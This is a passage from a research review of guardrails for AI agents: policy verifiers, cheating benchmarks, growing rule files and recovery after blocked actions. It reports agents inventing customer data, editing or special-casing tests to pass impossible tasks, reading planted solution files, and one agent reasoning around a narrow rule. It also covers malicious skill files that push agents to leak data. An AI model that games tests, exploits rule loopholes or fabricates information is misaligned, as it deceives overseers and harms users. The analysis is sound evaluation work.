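The 94.1% figure must refer to something else. With the policy verifier, at least 280 of GPT-OSS's shop runs contained invented information, but the verifier rejected a proposal in only 157 runs. So in at least 123 runs, the agent used invented information and the verifier rejected nothing. If those 123 were part of the 5.9% that got through, the verifier would have had to block about 2,000 such proposals in the other 157 runs, or 12 per run. Across the whole experiment, runs with any rejections averaged only two or three. The verifier may well have caught most of the violations it checked for, but the auditor was mainly finding a different kind.

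The airline results raise further doubts about the audit. According to the published percentages, 106 of GPT-OSS's 107 successful airline runs contained a violation, but at most 13 of its 343 failed runs did. The failed runs may seldom have got far enough to break a rule, or the script may have treated some normal part of finishing a task as a violation.

One published run makes the second explanation more plausible. GPT-OSS, working with the policy verifier, asks a customer for a user ID, looks up the booking and proposes a refund that the policy forbids. The verifier blocks the refund. The agent explains the rule and eventually transfers the customer to a person, which earns a full score. Sah and colleagues present this as a safe recovery, but they report no safe successes for GPT-OSS with this verifier on the airline tasks. Unless the run comes from outside the main experiment, the script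 must have marked it as a violation, perhaps because it counted the blocked refund. If the script counts blocked proposals, a run in which the agent recovers from a correct block can never count as a safe success.

The policy verifier also enforced the wrong rule. In another airline run, it required a passport, or an email address and postcode, before any change to a booking, although *τ-bench*'s airline policy requires only a user ID. Such a verifier can turn away customers who have done everything the policy requires, and this would appear in the results as the agent's failure to recover.

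These problems make it unwise to take the near-zero safe success rates literally. In *NOMOS*, the unguarded agent used a somewhat larger model and safely completed about a third of similar airline tasks. Differences in the models, tasks and simulated customers may explain part of the gap, but a stricter or faulty audit could also explain much of it.

### Did blocked agents find other unsafe routes?

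Dantas and colleagues feature *The Verifier Tax* prominently in their systematic review. They say few tasks ended safely "because agents found other unsafe routes". They describe a verifier that blocks invented IDs and an agent that keeps inventing new ones until it gets stuck in a loop.

This doesn't match the experiment well. GPT-OSS was already inventing information in the shop when there was no verifier to avoid. In the John Doe example, the agent was reacting to a reluctant customer, not to a block. Loops were also rare. In more than 95% of cases, the verifier accepted the agent's next proposal after a single rejection, and only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier included three rejections in a row.

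With the policy verifier, safe success (SSR) stayed at zero for GPT-OSS on the airline tasks and rose slightly in the other three combinations of model and task set. The review's summary table nevertheless lists the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR". Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study on one benchmark.

Their explanation could still be right for GLM on the airline tasks. Across all three designs, the audit found invented information in 68.9% of those runs, missing identity checks in 42.4% and missing consent in 20.7%. These pooled rates are low enough that the designs could still differ widely. The verifier might have reduced missing identity checks but caused more invented IDs, or it might have reduced both. A table of violation types by design would show which happened, and the logs should contain the data for it.

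Sah and colleagues put more weight on the agents' inability to recover, reporting that in nearly 85% of interventions the agent failed to find a safe alternative. But the same models failed 83% of their runs without any verifier, so the 85% figure is not strong evidence that blocks cause agents to fail. The table compares the success rates of runs in which the policy verifier rejected at least one proposal with the overall success rates.

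| Model and tasks | Runs with a rejection | Success in those runs | Success in all runs with the policy verifier | Success without a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 82 of 150 | 20.9% | 23.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 157 of 345 | 17.4% | 21.5% | 21.2% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 41 of 150 | 23.9% | 25.3% | 28.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 154 of 345 | 6.1% | 5.5% | 4.9% |

Runs with a rejection succeeded almost as often as the others. These successes include unsafe ones, so the percentages overstate how often agents recovered by finishing the task by a permitted route. Sah and colleagues give separate figures for what they call safety rejections, but there were very few of these. GPT-OSS succeeded after 8 of 25 such rejections on the airline tasks and after none of three on the shop tasks.

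Tool errors seem to have done more damage than the verifiers. With both verifiers, models and sets of tasks combined, 21.3% of runs succeeded when there were no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% with rejections only, 13.1% with tool errors only and 7.7% with both. Hard tasks probably lead to more rejections, tool errors and failures, so even these gaps may not be effects of the rejections and errors themselves.

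Dantas and colleagues also offer a hypothesis for why blocks might make an agent's later behaviour worse. A model's training data may contain few conversations in which a verifier refuses an action, so a refusal puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. A model that makes a mistake at each step with probability $\varepsilon$ would normally make about $T\varepsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps. In unfamiliar situations, each mistake can lead to even less familiar situations, and the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T^2\varepsilon$. Nobody has tested this on blocked agents. The small difference between 21.3% and 18.7% gives no sign of a large effect here, but these models failed so often anyway that it would be hard to see.

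### Coding tests that count several ways of cheating

Tests with coding agents can show more clearly whether a failure was removed or replaced, because researchers can close one route to cheating and check whether the agent takes another. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this in *ImpossibleBench* with tasks that no honest agent can pass. They altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification, which they told the agents to follow.

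In the earlier discount example, the specification might ask for 10% off a price of 100 while the test expects 85. A correct function returns 90 and fails. Any agent that passes must have cheated, whatever method it used, so researchers don't need a complete list of methods to measure the total. Zhong and colleagues found four:

- The agent edits the test to expect 90.
- It adds a special case that returns 85 when the price is exactly 100.
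- It returns an object that claims to be equal to any number.
- It makes the function keep a record of earlier calls and return a different answer the next time, which can satisfy two contradictory tests.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the 349 software tasks when one expected value was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On tasks with contradictory tests, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods in more than 14% of cases.

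Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests. When the tests were read-only, editing them no longer helped. Read-only access worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, so the model did not replace every edit with another kind of cheating. But models still wrote special cases for the tests and created objects that falsely compared as equal, and some still passed impossible tasks. Models performed better on ordinary tasks with read-only tests than with hidden ones.

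Hiding the tests from agents reduced passes on the impossible tasks to almost zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from agents writing flexible code to handle unexpected tests. But agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks, presumably because they couldn't use the tests to check their work.

The experiment still can't show how much of the cheating with read-only tests replaced test editing. An agent that added a special case might have done so even if it could edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues break down the cheating methods by model, but not by level of access. They also enforced the read-only condition by undoing edits before scoring. An agent whose edits are silently undone may have less reason to try another method than one whose edits are explicitly refused.

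Allowing the agent to stop worked better for some models. When Zhong and colleagues let agents report a faulty task to a person and end the run, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. These rates cover every method of cheating, so GPT-5 and o3 did not just switch methods. The loss of ordinary performance was fairly small.

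#### Newer models and narrow instructions

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested newer models with written instructions, which is closer to how AgentGuard works. They took 89 command-line and coding tasks and added an `admin` folder containing the reference solution and the tests. The operating system recorded any access to these files. Each agent attempted every task once with no warning and once with each of four instructions.

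| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Don't exploit a possible leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read the `admin` folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

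For four of the five models, a vague instruction prevented around half of the cheating, and a specific one prevented nearly all of it. The figures from runs without a warning may overstate deliberate cheating, though, because the task itself didn't ban the folder. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it.

Naming the folder was not clearly better than prohibiting access to solutions and tests in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed the files in 14 of 86 runs when told not to read the folder, and in 6 of 86 under the broader ban. This difference could be due to chance, but one of GLM-5.2's runs shows how a narrow rule can fail. The agent had already run the solution and test scripts, and it wrote in its reasoning, "The instruction says don't read content, not don't run." The recording system caught this because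 running a script requires opening it. A monitor that looked only for commands that display a file would have missed it and reported that the rule had worked.

Roth and colleagues point out that their system has the same limitation on a larger scale. It detects only access to the planted files, so an agent that avoids the folder but exploits a weakness in the task counts as honest. The zeros therefore show only that agents stopped using one route. Roth and colleagues also report how often agents accessed the folder, but not how many tasks they solved under each instruction, so the effect on capability is unknown.

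How often a model cheats by one route is a poor guide to how often it cheats by another. The same four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, cheated on 78% to 100% of a sample of impossible tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. GLM-5.2 cheated least often of the four on these tasks, although it had cheated most often on the planted files.

#### Counting cheating and correct work together

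*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closest to measuring everything at once. It gives agents work such as cleaning data, searching logs and making programs faster. A grader outside the agent's workspace recomputes the correct answer. Separate rules check the log for six kinds of cheating, including copying leaked answers, tampering with the scoring code and faking earlier steps, so a run can reach the correct answer and still be flagged for cheating.

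In one task, an agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. An agent running o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. After Thaman removed access to that file, the same agent solved the task honestly. This failure counts as removed because the agent stopped cheating and still did the work.

Thaman applied this and other protections to the whole benchmark with 13 models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The protections limited access to files, checked intermediate steps and guarded the scoring process. Cheating fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while correct results fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 0.8% includes all six kinds of cheating, so agents can't have replaced much of one kind with another.

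Thaman doesn't report how many of the cheating runs were also correct, but the totals limit how much safe success could have changed. Before the protections, safe success was between 76.7%, if every cheating run was correct, and 83.2%, if none was. Afterwards, it was between 82.0% and 82.8%. The protections therefore lowered safe success by at most 1.2 percentage points or raised it by up to 6.1, and they probably raised it.

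A new kind of cheating could still have escaped the count. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no cheating, but with so few runs, the true share of unflagged runs with cheating could be almost 6%, about as large as the entire original problem. The detection rules and the protections also target many of the same tricks. For instance, once the answer file is gone, the rule that looks for agents reading it can't trigger, and an agent that switches to an unfamiliar trick may not trigger the other rules either.

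Such tricks probably exist for many tasks. *ImpossibleBench* avoids the problem by using impossible tasks, so every pass is a sign of cheating, but this method doesn't work for solvable tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes tasks with several distinct exploits, where blocking one led an agent to reveal others. That agent was told to cheat, so an ordinary agent may search less persistently for exploits.

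When a task can be completed, an evaluator can compare an agent's results on two sets of tests. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a benchmark called SpecBench, in which agents can see tests of individual features, but the tests of whether those features work together are hidden. An agent that only satisfies the visible tests should do much worse on the hidden ones. Honest mistakes could also cause a gap, but the comparison can expose special-casing without anyone having to predict its form.

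## Whether a rule still works on new tasks, new models and later work

A guardrail can eliminate a failure in one experiment and be of little use a month later. How widely a good result applies depends on how closely the evaluation resembled the failures that led to the rule. For example, researchers could put AgentGuard's rule against weakening a failing test through four evaluations, each further from the original discount bug than the last.

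| Test | For the rule about failing tests |
|---|---|
| The same failure again | The agent gets the discount bug again, with the same code and the same test |
| New tasks of the same kind | The agent has to fix a shipping-cost function whose test also fails |
| Another model or set of tools | A different model gets the shipping task, or the agent edits files through a new tool |
| Ordinary use over months | Developers leave the rule switched on while the project, its tests and the model change |

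A rule that only prohibited changing the expected price of 90 would stop the original failure every time but would not cover shipping costs. A more general rule might cover both but still depend on how one model tends to behave or on the name of one tool. Only ordinary use includes the many routine requests where a rule has no failure to prevent and can only interfere. AIR's eradication rates come from repeating the original tasks, while AgentGuard's results come from new tasks of the same kind in the same project.

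### Why repeating the original failures flatters a rule

Agents vary from run to run, so a task that failed once may succeed the next time even if the new rule does nothing. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of failing each of 100 tasks. It fails about 30 of them, somebody writes 30 useless rules, and the agent repeats the failed tasks. It now fails about nine, so the rules seem to have removed 70% of the failures. Repeating the failed tasks without the rules would show about the same drop. This problem is smaller for failures that happen almost every time, such as the critical ones that Dai and colleagues reran.

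*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests can mislead. It studied AHE, a system that uses failed runs to rewrite an agent's *harness* (the prompts, tools, memory and checks around the model). AHE is designed to solve more tasks, not to prevent violations, but it learns in much the same way as a guardrail generator.

With the original harness, three models solved an average of 67.6% of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. AHE then revised the harness using those same tasks. The score rose to 79.0% when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. But the models solved 82.0% with the original harness when they also had five attempts, so the extra attempts could account for the whole gain. With the revised harness and a single attempt, they solved only 69.7%.

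The researchers then let AHE learn from 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the other 34. The average score was 63.2% before and after. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could have missed a small real gain.

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, had more success with AHE, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After five passes through 80 training tasks, the agent solved 43 of them, up from 34. It had learned to solve 13 more but could no longer solve four that it had solved at the start. It also solved five more of 55 new tasks from the same sources, and five more of 80 tasks from other subjects. Part of the improvement may be luck, since the unchanged agent's score on the 55 tasks varied by two between measurements. After the fourth pass, a faulty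 update left the agent able to solve only six of the 80 training tasks, but the fifth pass repaired it.

Choosing the best version can also inflate a result. Another system in the same study, TF-GRPO, gained 17.1 points on the tasks Zheng and colleagues used to select a version and 3.6 points on new tasks from the same sources, but lost 2.5 points on other subjects.

### The same guardrail on other models

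The best evidence on transfer between models concerns SkillSonar, a guardrail that Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built in *Defense-as-Skill* to protect agents from malicious skill files. These files lead an agent to leak data or do damage while it carries out ordinary work. SkillSonar is itself a skill, and its instructions are to check each sensitive action against the user's task, then go ahead, choose a narrower action or ask for confirmation. Because it is a skill, the agent can ignore it.

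A search program repeatedly rewrote SkillSonar using runs in which the open-weight model GLM-5 had faced malicious skills. Yang and colleagues then gave the finished text, unchanged, to other models. They also held back two types of attack from the search, in which the agent exceeds its authority or mishandles private data. The table shows the attack success rate and the score on the user's task, without and with SkillSonar.

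| Model | Familiar attacks that succeeded | New attack types that succeeded | Task score, familiar attacks | Task score, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 48.2% → 10.4% | 60.6% → 11.5% | 81.1 → 77.9 | 83.9 → 71.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% → 9.6% | 70.7% → 25.4% | 76.4 → 73.0 | 73.7 → 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% → 1.9% | 55.9% → 3.4% | 73.1 → 53.3 | 76.6 → 52.8 |

SkillSonar's protection carried over well to other models, though less so to Kimi-K2.6, where the success rate of familiar attacks fell only from 41.7% to 19.9%. Its effect on capability was much less predictable. The same text barely affected Haiku 4.5's work but cut GPT-5.4's task score by more than a quarter. Testing only on Haiku 4.5 would not have revealed that loss.

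The attack rate fell further for GPT-5.4, the more capable of the two models, so there is no sign here that the benefit shrinks as models improve. But these failures come from malicious instructions, which a stronger model may follow just as readily and more competently. The result is therefore little evidence about rules against an agent's own mistakes.

Harnesses built to raise scores have had mixed results on new models. *StateM* (2026) describes a set of checks and repair steps for Terminal-Bench, developed with GPT-5.5 and then frozen. With it, the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 76.7% to 85.4%, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.3%, compared with a reference score of 84.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not improve, going from 82.7% to 82.0%. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness learned with GPT-5.3-Codex helped all six other models, with gains from 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 to 23.3 for GLM-5.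 The paper suggests that stronger models may have less room to gain, but GPT-4.1, which gained least, is a poor example of this because it is older than the model that produced the harness.

Zheng and colleagues also swapped harnesses between models. AHE's changes for DeepSeek raised a GLM model's score on new tasks by 7.3 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. Its changes for GPT-5.4 raised that model's score by 5.5 points and lowered GLM's by 7.3. The differences are two to four tasks out of 55, so the smallest could easily be chance. But Zheng and colleagues have a plausible explanation, which is that DeepSeek's failed runs led AHE to work on verification and recovery from tool errors, while GPT-5.4's led it to work on the required form of output files. A fix for one model's usual mistakes may only add steps for a model that makes different ones.

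None of these studies tested a generated guardrail against an agent's own mistakes across several generations of one model family. Studies of ordinary use come closer, but their controls are far weaker.

### Eighteen rules and no repeats

Aggarwal and Ghalaty followed a team at Microsoft for four weeks and 11 recorded working sessions. When a developer accepted a review comment about a mistake that seemed likely to recur, the team turned the comment into a permanent rule in a file that every agent loads. The file grew from five rules to 18. Seven of these came from human reviewers, and the rest came from automated reviewers, production errors and the team's own analysis. One rule concerns the wording of log messages, and another requires the agent to add each new internal connection to a security list.

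The researchers tracked nine kinds of mistake, and none recurred after the team wrote a rule against it. They summarise this as no repeats in 74 session-exposures, but that figure counts each session once for every rule already in force, up to nine times. The 74 exposures come from at most ten sessions. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for generating code, and they account for at most 36 exposures. In the other seven, the agent reviewed code, investigated incidents or did maintenance, so it may have had little opportunity to make the mistakes. Even a coding session tests the rule about the security list only if the task needs a new connection.

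To see how much this matters, suppose that one session in five calls for the relevant code, and that an agent without the rule then makes the mistake one time in ten. Each exposure carries a 2% chance of a repeat. If the exposures were independent, completely useless rules would still produce a perfect record with probability

$$0.98^{74} \approx 22\%.$$

The real chances could be higher or lower. Aggarwal and Ghalaty do not report how often each mistake occurred before its rule was added, and had no comparable sessions without rules. A model update could have ended some of the mistakes. Developers who had just seen a correction may have phrased their requests more carefully, and reviewers may have stopped looking for a mistake they thought was fixed.

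Aggarwal and Ghalaty also claim that reviewers' attention moved from small errors to design. Only 14% of comments in 36 reviews concerned mechanical errors or style, but there is again no figure from before the rules. They call their results observational and recommend a controlled trial. The study provides good evidence that a working team can maintain such a file, but its evidence that the file prevented anything is weak.

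### One developer's 118 failures

Aliabadi kept a more detailed record that covered failures as well as rules. For six weeks he used three AI agent tools to maintain a private repository of job applications, language study and deadlines. He required every repeatable failure to go into a log with its fix, and he counted a failure as not recurring only if at least seven days passed without another of the same kind.

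| Kind of failure | Total | Recurred | Did not recur | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Fault in the agent tool or its provider | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Synchronisation | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Broken rule | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk to secrets or privacy | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
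| Other | 16 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| **All** | **118** | **39** | **8** | **71** |

Comparing 39 with 8 exaggerates how often fixes failed, because a repeat could enter the log the next day, while confirming that a failure had not recurred took a week. Also, not every fix involved a guardrail. Aliabadi responded to 23 failures with a written rule, to 38 with code or configuration, and to the other 57 by correcting only the document or record.

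Stale documentation means statements that were once true and became false as the files around them changed. He found 35 of the 48 cases in one day, during two thorough audits, so the total depends heavily on how hard he looked. The dates are more informative, because they show new kinds of stale statement appearing after each check was added. Outdated counts appeared after he added a check for files that must change together, and references to retired scripts appeared after he added a check for counts. Each check dealt with its own pattern, but the repository kept changing in ways that no check covered.

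In logs from 74 sessions, a script that inspects commands and blocks forbidden ones stopped 13 of 19 attempts to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite the repository's shared history. The counts don't show how many of these attempts would have done damage. The script also blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and made the same error again weeks later. It could miss a forbidden command when an extra option came before the forbidden part.

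One fix caused a new kind of failure. Aliabadi had the repository synchronise in the background so that agents would not work on outdated copies. The synchronisation program set aside and restored unsaved edits 197 times, which sometimes created file conflicts while an agent was working.

He designed the system, wrote most of the fixes and decided the cases where the two models classified a failure differently. A case study like this can show that such problems occur and trace how one fix led to the next problem, which a short benchmark run would miss, but it cannot establish how common the problems are elsewhere.

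### Why rules pile up and go out of date

Aliabadi's main rule file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, until he capped its size. The rules then moved into other files, and their total length rose from 4,921 words to a peak of 17,366. He cut it to 11,877 by hand, but three weeks later it had grown back to 15,122.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, found the same pattern in the instruction files of 1,867 software repositories. On average, the number of instructions more than tripled over a file's lifetime. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in mass rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file. Outside these rewrites, people became less likely to delete an instruction as it aged, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were mainly removing obsolete rules.

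Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a rule and then don't dare to remove it. If they add $A$ instructions with each change to the project and never delete a fraction $S$ of them, the expected size after $t$ changes is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}|D_t| \approx A\,S\,t.$$

He estimates $S$ at 74.5%. A file that gained ten instructions per change would therefore keep about 745 of the 1,000 added over 100 changes, unless somebody rewrote it. This figure is extrapolated from much shorter histories, but it explains why a file can keep growing even when the work stays the same.

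Having a model maintain the rules may make this worse. Chakrabarti had models discover hidden requirements by adding and removing instructions over 15 rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with 1.7 times as many instructions as the reference solution, and the much stronger Claude Opus 5 with 6.7 times as many. Both kept shorter lists when they could add comments explaining why each instruction was there. AgentGuard's links between rules and evidence could serve the same purpose.

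A rule can go out of date when a tool changes. If the airline replaced its flight-changing tool with one that had a different name, a guardrail triggered by the old name would stop running without raising an error. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) treats such changes as a separate source of failure. It adds tools, skills and other agents in stages and tests whether experience from earlier versions helps or interferes.

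A newer model may also no longer make the mistake. Engineers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early when it estimated that it was near its context limit, so they periodically restarted the agent with notes from its earlier work. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, and they removed the restarts.

Rules can also conflict. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes cases where a single request contained both an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and a ban on comments. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newest models and found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. This is the clearest sign that stronger models need fewer written rules. But Anthropic published no scores to support this finding, and coding evaluations could easily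 miss rare accidents such as deleted files, which some of the old instructions were meant to prevent.

### Testing a rule by removing it

The direct way to test whether a rule is still useful is to remove it and see whether the failure returns. Aliabadi did this for five past failures, restoring the repository to its state just before each fix and running the original task three times with the fix and three times without it. The table shows how often each failure occurred with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

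| Past failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated counts in documentation | Code check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Forbidden dash in a cover letter | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Command that wiped unsaved notes | Blocking script | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a job takes | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

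Only the test with the reversed decision is evidence that a fix is obsolete. In the cover-letter test, a written ban on the dash stayed in place throughout. In the test with unsaved notes, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the script had nothing to block. In the last test, the agent saw deadlines that looked close and followed another rule to put off inessential work. That rule also stopped one of the runs in the first test.

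Sonnet 4.5 did attempt the time estimates, but got them badly wrong in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it. The rule may never have worked, which is a different reason to delete it. The original failures also involved other models, so their absence on Sonnet 5.5 doesn't prove that newer models no longer fail this way.

Three runs are far too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if none of them fails, the true rate could be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. Aliabadi's 30 runs cost about $3.55 in total, so at the same price 59 runs would cost about $7 and 299 about $35.

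A more reliable retirement test would go as follows:

1. Save the task that led to each rule, the reason for the rule and the model that failed.
2. When the model or a tool changes, run that task and several similar ones in a copy of the project, with and without the rule.
3. Count only runs in which the agent reaches the situation that the rule is about.
4. Include permitted work that resembles the failure, such as a legitimate edit to a test, to see whether the rule causes over-refusal.
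5. Retire the rule if the failure stays away in enough runs, and restore it if the failure returns.

Overlapping rules make it harder to test whether a rule is still needed. If two rules prevent the same failure, removing either one alone changes nothing, so somebody may delete both. Testing every combination of AgentGuard's 15 guardrails would take $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ set-ups, so it is more practical to remove rules with the same purpose together. But when Anthropic's engineers cut back their harness drastically, performance fell and they couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so they then removed one part at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, a separate agent that checked the work had become unnecessary on easier tasks but still caught problems on harder ones, so testing only on easy tasks would have led them to remove it too soon.

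The number of clean runs needed before removing a guardrail depends on how much harm the failure would do. A written rule about time estimates can be removed after a modest test, since the worst outcome is another bad estimate. A script that prevents the loss of unsaved work may be worth keeping even after 299 clean runs, if it seldom blocks anything else.

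## What the agent does after a block

After a guardrail blocks an action, the agent's next step decides whether the run ends in safe success, lost work or another violation.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund an order, and the agent calls the refund tool without checking who the customer is. An enforced guardrail blocks the call. The block is correct even if the customer owns the order, because the agent doesn't know that yet. At least five things could happen next:

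| Response | After the blocked refund | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The run ends without a refund | A genuine customer loses out |
| Retry blindly | The agent learns only that the call failed, and tries again | It repeats the call, or issues store credit without an identity check |
| Retry with the reason | The agent learns that the identity check is missing and asks for the customer's email address | It misunderstands the reason or makes up an address |
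| Follow a supplied alternative | The agent receives the permitted steps: look up the customer, compare the profile with the order, then refund | The steps are wrong or don't fit the case |
| Hand over to a person | A member of staff reads the conversation and decides | Delays, staff time and needless handovers |

If the guardrail makes 100 such blocks and 95 of the customers are genuine, 95 people don't get their refunds when the agent stops there. If the agent instead goes on to complete the identity check for 80% of the genuine customers, 76 get their refunds and 19 don't.

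Dai and Wang's rules include an alternative in their Instead field, but only as text that the agent can ignore. Sah and colleagues' verifiers returned a reason with each rejection, but the two small models in that study failed most of the tasks with or without a verifier.

### Returning the reason for a block

*GuardianAgentBench* combines giving a reason for the block with handing over to a person. Naik and colleagues gave agents 580 scenarios involving customer service, email, calendars and similar office work. They sorted the failures into five types, then designed three guardrails by hand to prevent the common ones. The table shows how often each type occurred when Claude Opus 4.5 ran in LlamaIndex, a framework for building agents.

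| Failure | Example | Share of failures | Guardrail that fits it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a required call | Creating an event without checking for conflicts | 45.8% | Tool coverage check |
| Repeating a call | Making the same unsuitable call again instead of changing approach | 22.3% | Relevance and cost check |
| Invalid or missing details | Giving a date in the wrong format | 15.4% | Argument validation |
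| Choosing the wrong tool | Looking for free slots when the task needs a conflict check | 15.3% | Relevance and cost check |
| Wrong order | Cancelling an order before checking whether it is eligible | 1.2% | None specifically |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out all three checks on each proposed call before the tool runs. If the call fails a check, the agent receives an explanation, such as that a user ID is missing, and revises its plan. If the problem remains after two retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently, alerts a person and sends them the full history of the run.

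Opus 4.5 passed 429 of 580 scenarios without the guardrails. With them, it passed 30 of the 151 it had failed (19.9%) and failed two of the 429 it had passed (0.5%), so its success rate rose from 74.0% to 78.8%. Random variation between runs should produce about as many new passes as new failures, so 30 against two is good evidence of a real improvement.

The guardrails also did better than safety instructions in the system prompt. The instructions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points, but raised Opus 4.5's by only 0.4 and lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.3. The guardrails raised the scores of all six models that Naik and colleagues tested, by 2.8 to 7.7 points.

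Four-fifths of Opus 4.5's failures remained, however. One possible reason is that the checks run only when the agent proposes a tool call. An agent that skips the last required call and goes straight to its final answer never triggers them, and missing calls were the most common failure. Naik and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining 121 failures ended with an alert to a person. A run that stops and asks for help is much better than one that goes wrong unnoticed, but both count as failures here.

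Many of the failures were also ordinary mistakes rather than safety violations. To pass, an agent had to give a correct answer and match a reference sequence of tool calls, so even a redundant lookup could count against it. Sonnet 4.5 both ran the guardrails and judged the results. Its judgments matched people's on 56 of 60 sampled cases, but if it misinterprets a scenario, it could give the agent bad feedback and then approve the outcome.

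### Repairing text and repairing plans

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared blind retries with two kinds of repair. They work for Responsible AI Labs, which publishes the product they tested. The product scores a model's answer from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy, reliability and transparency. Of 4,276 answers from four models, 426 had an overall score below 7.

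Each of the 426 answers then went through three treatments, with up to three attempts in each. In a blind retry, the original model answered again without feedback. In self-repair, it received the scores and the reasons for them. In the third, a separate safety-tuned model rewrote the answer using the same kind of feedback.

| Treatment | Answers that reached the threshold | The same, on five qualities only | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
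|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Not given | 4.70 |
| Blind retry | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Self-repair with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Rewriting by a separate model | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The five-quality column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, on which between 82% and 93% of all answers failed. Verma and colleagues consider these weaknesses too deep to fix by repairing individual answers. The column may overstate how well self-repair works, since some of the original answers might already have passed on the other five qualities. The gap between self-repair and blind retries is the fairest measure of the feedback's value. It is 11.2 points on all eight qualities and 6.8 on the five.

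Rewriting fixed nearly everything but reduced usefulness by 22.3%. A rewriter can raise a safety score by removing the specific advice the user wanted. The 96.9% figure also partly measures how well the rewriter satisfies this scoring system, because the same system provides the feedback and judges the result.

Self-repair doesn't seem to make answers less useful. Verma and colleagues cite a statistical test for this conclusion (p = 0.177), but it compares self-repair with blind retries rather than with the original answers. The averages still support the conclusion, since the repaired answers were rated slightly more useful than the originals. However, 21 of the 169 answers that self-repair failed to fix ended up worse than before.

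#### Tool calls

Verma and colleagues tested agents on 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and system administration. They ran every scenario with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Protection | Unsafe calls carried out | Tasks completed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 70.2% | – |
| Check the agent's text | 8.1% | 71.0% | 2.0% |
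| Check each tool call | 7.7% | 70.8% | 2.2% |
| Check each call and repair the plan | 7.1% | 71.3% | 1.7% |

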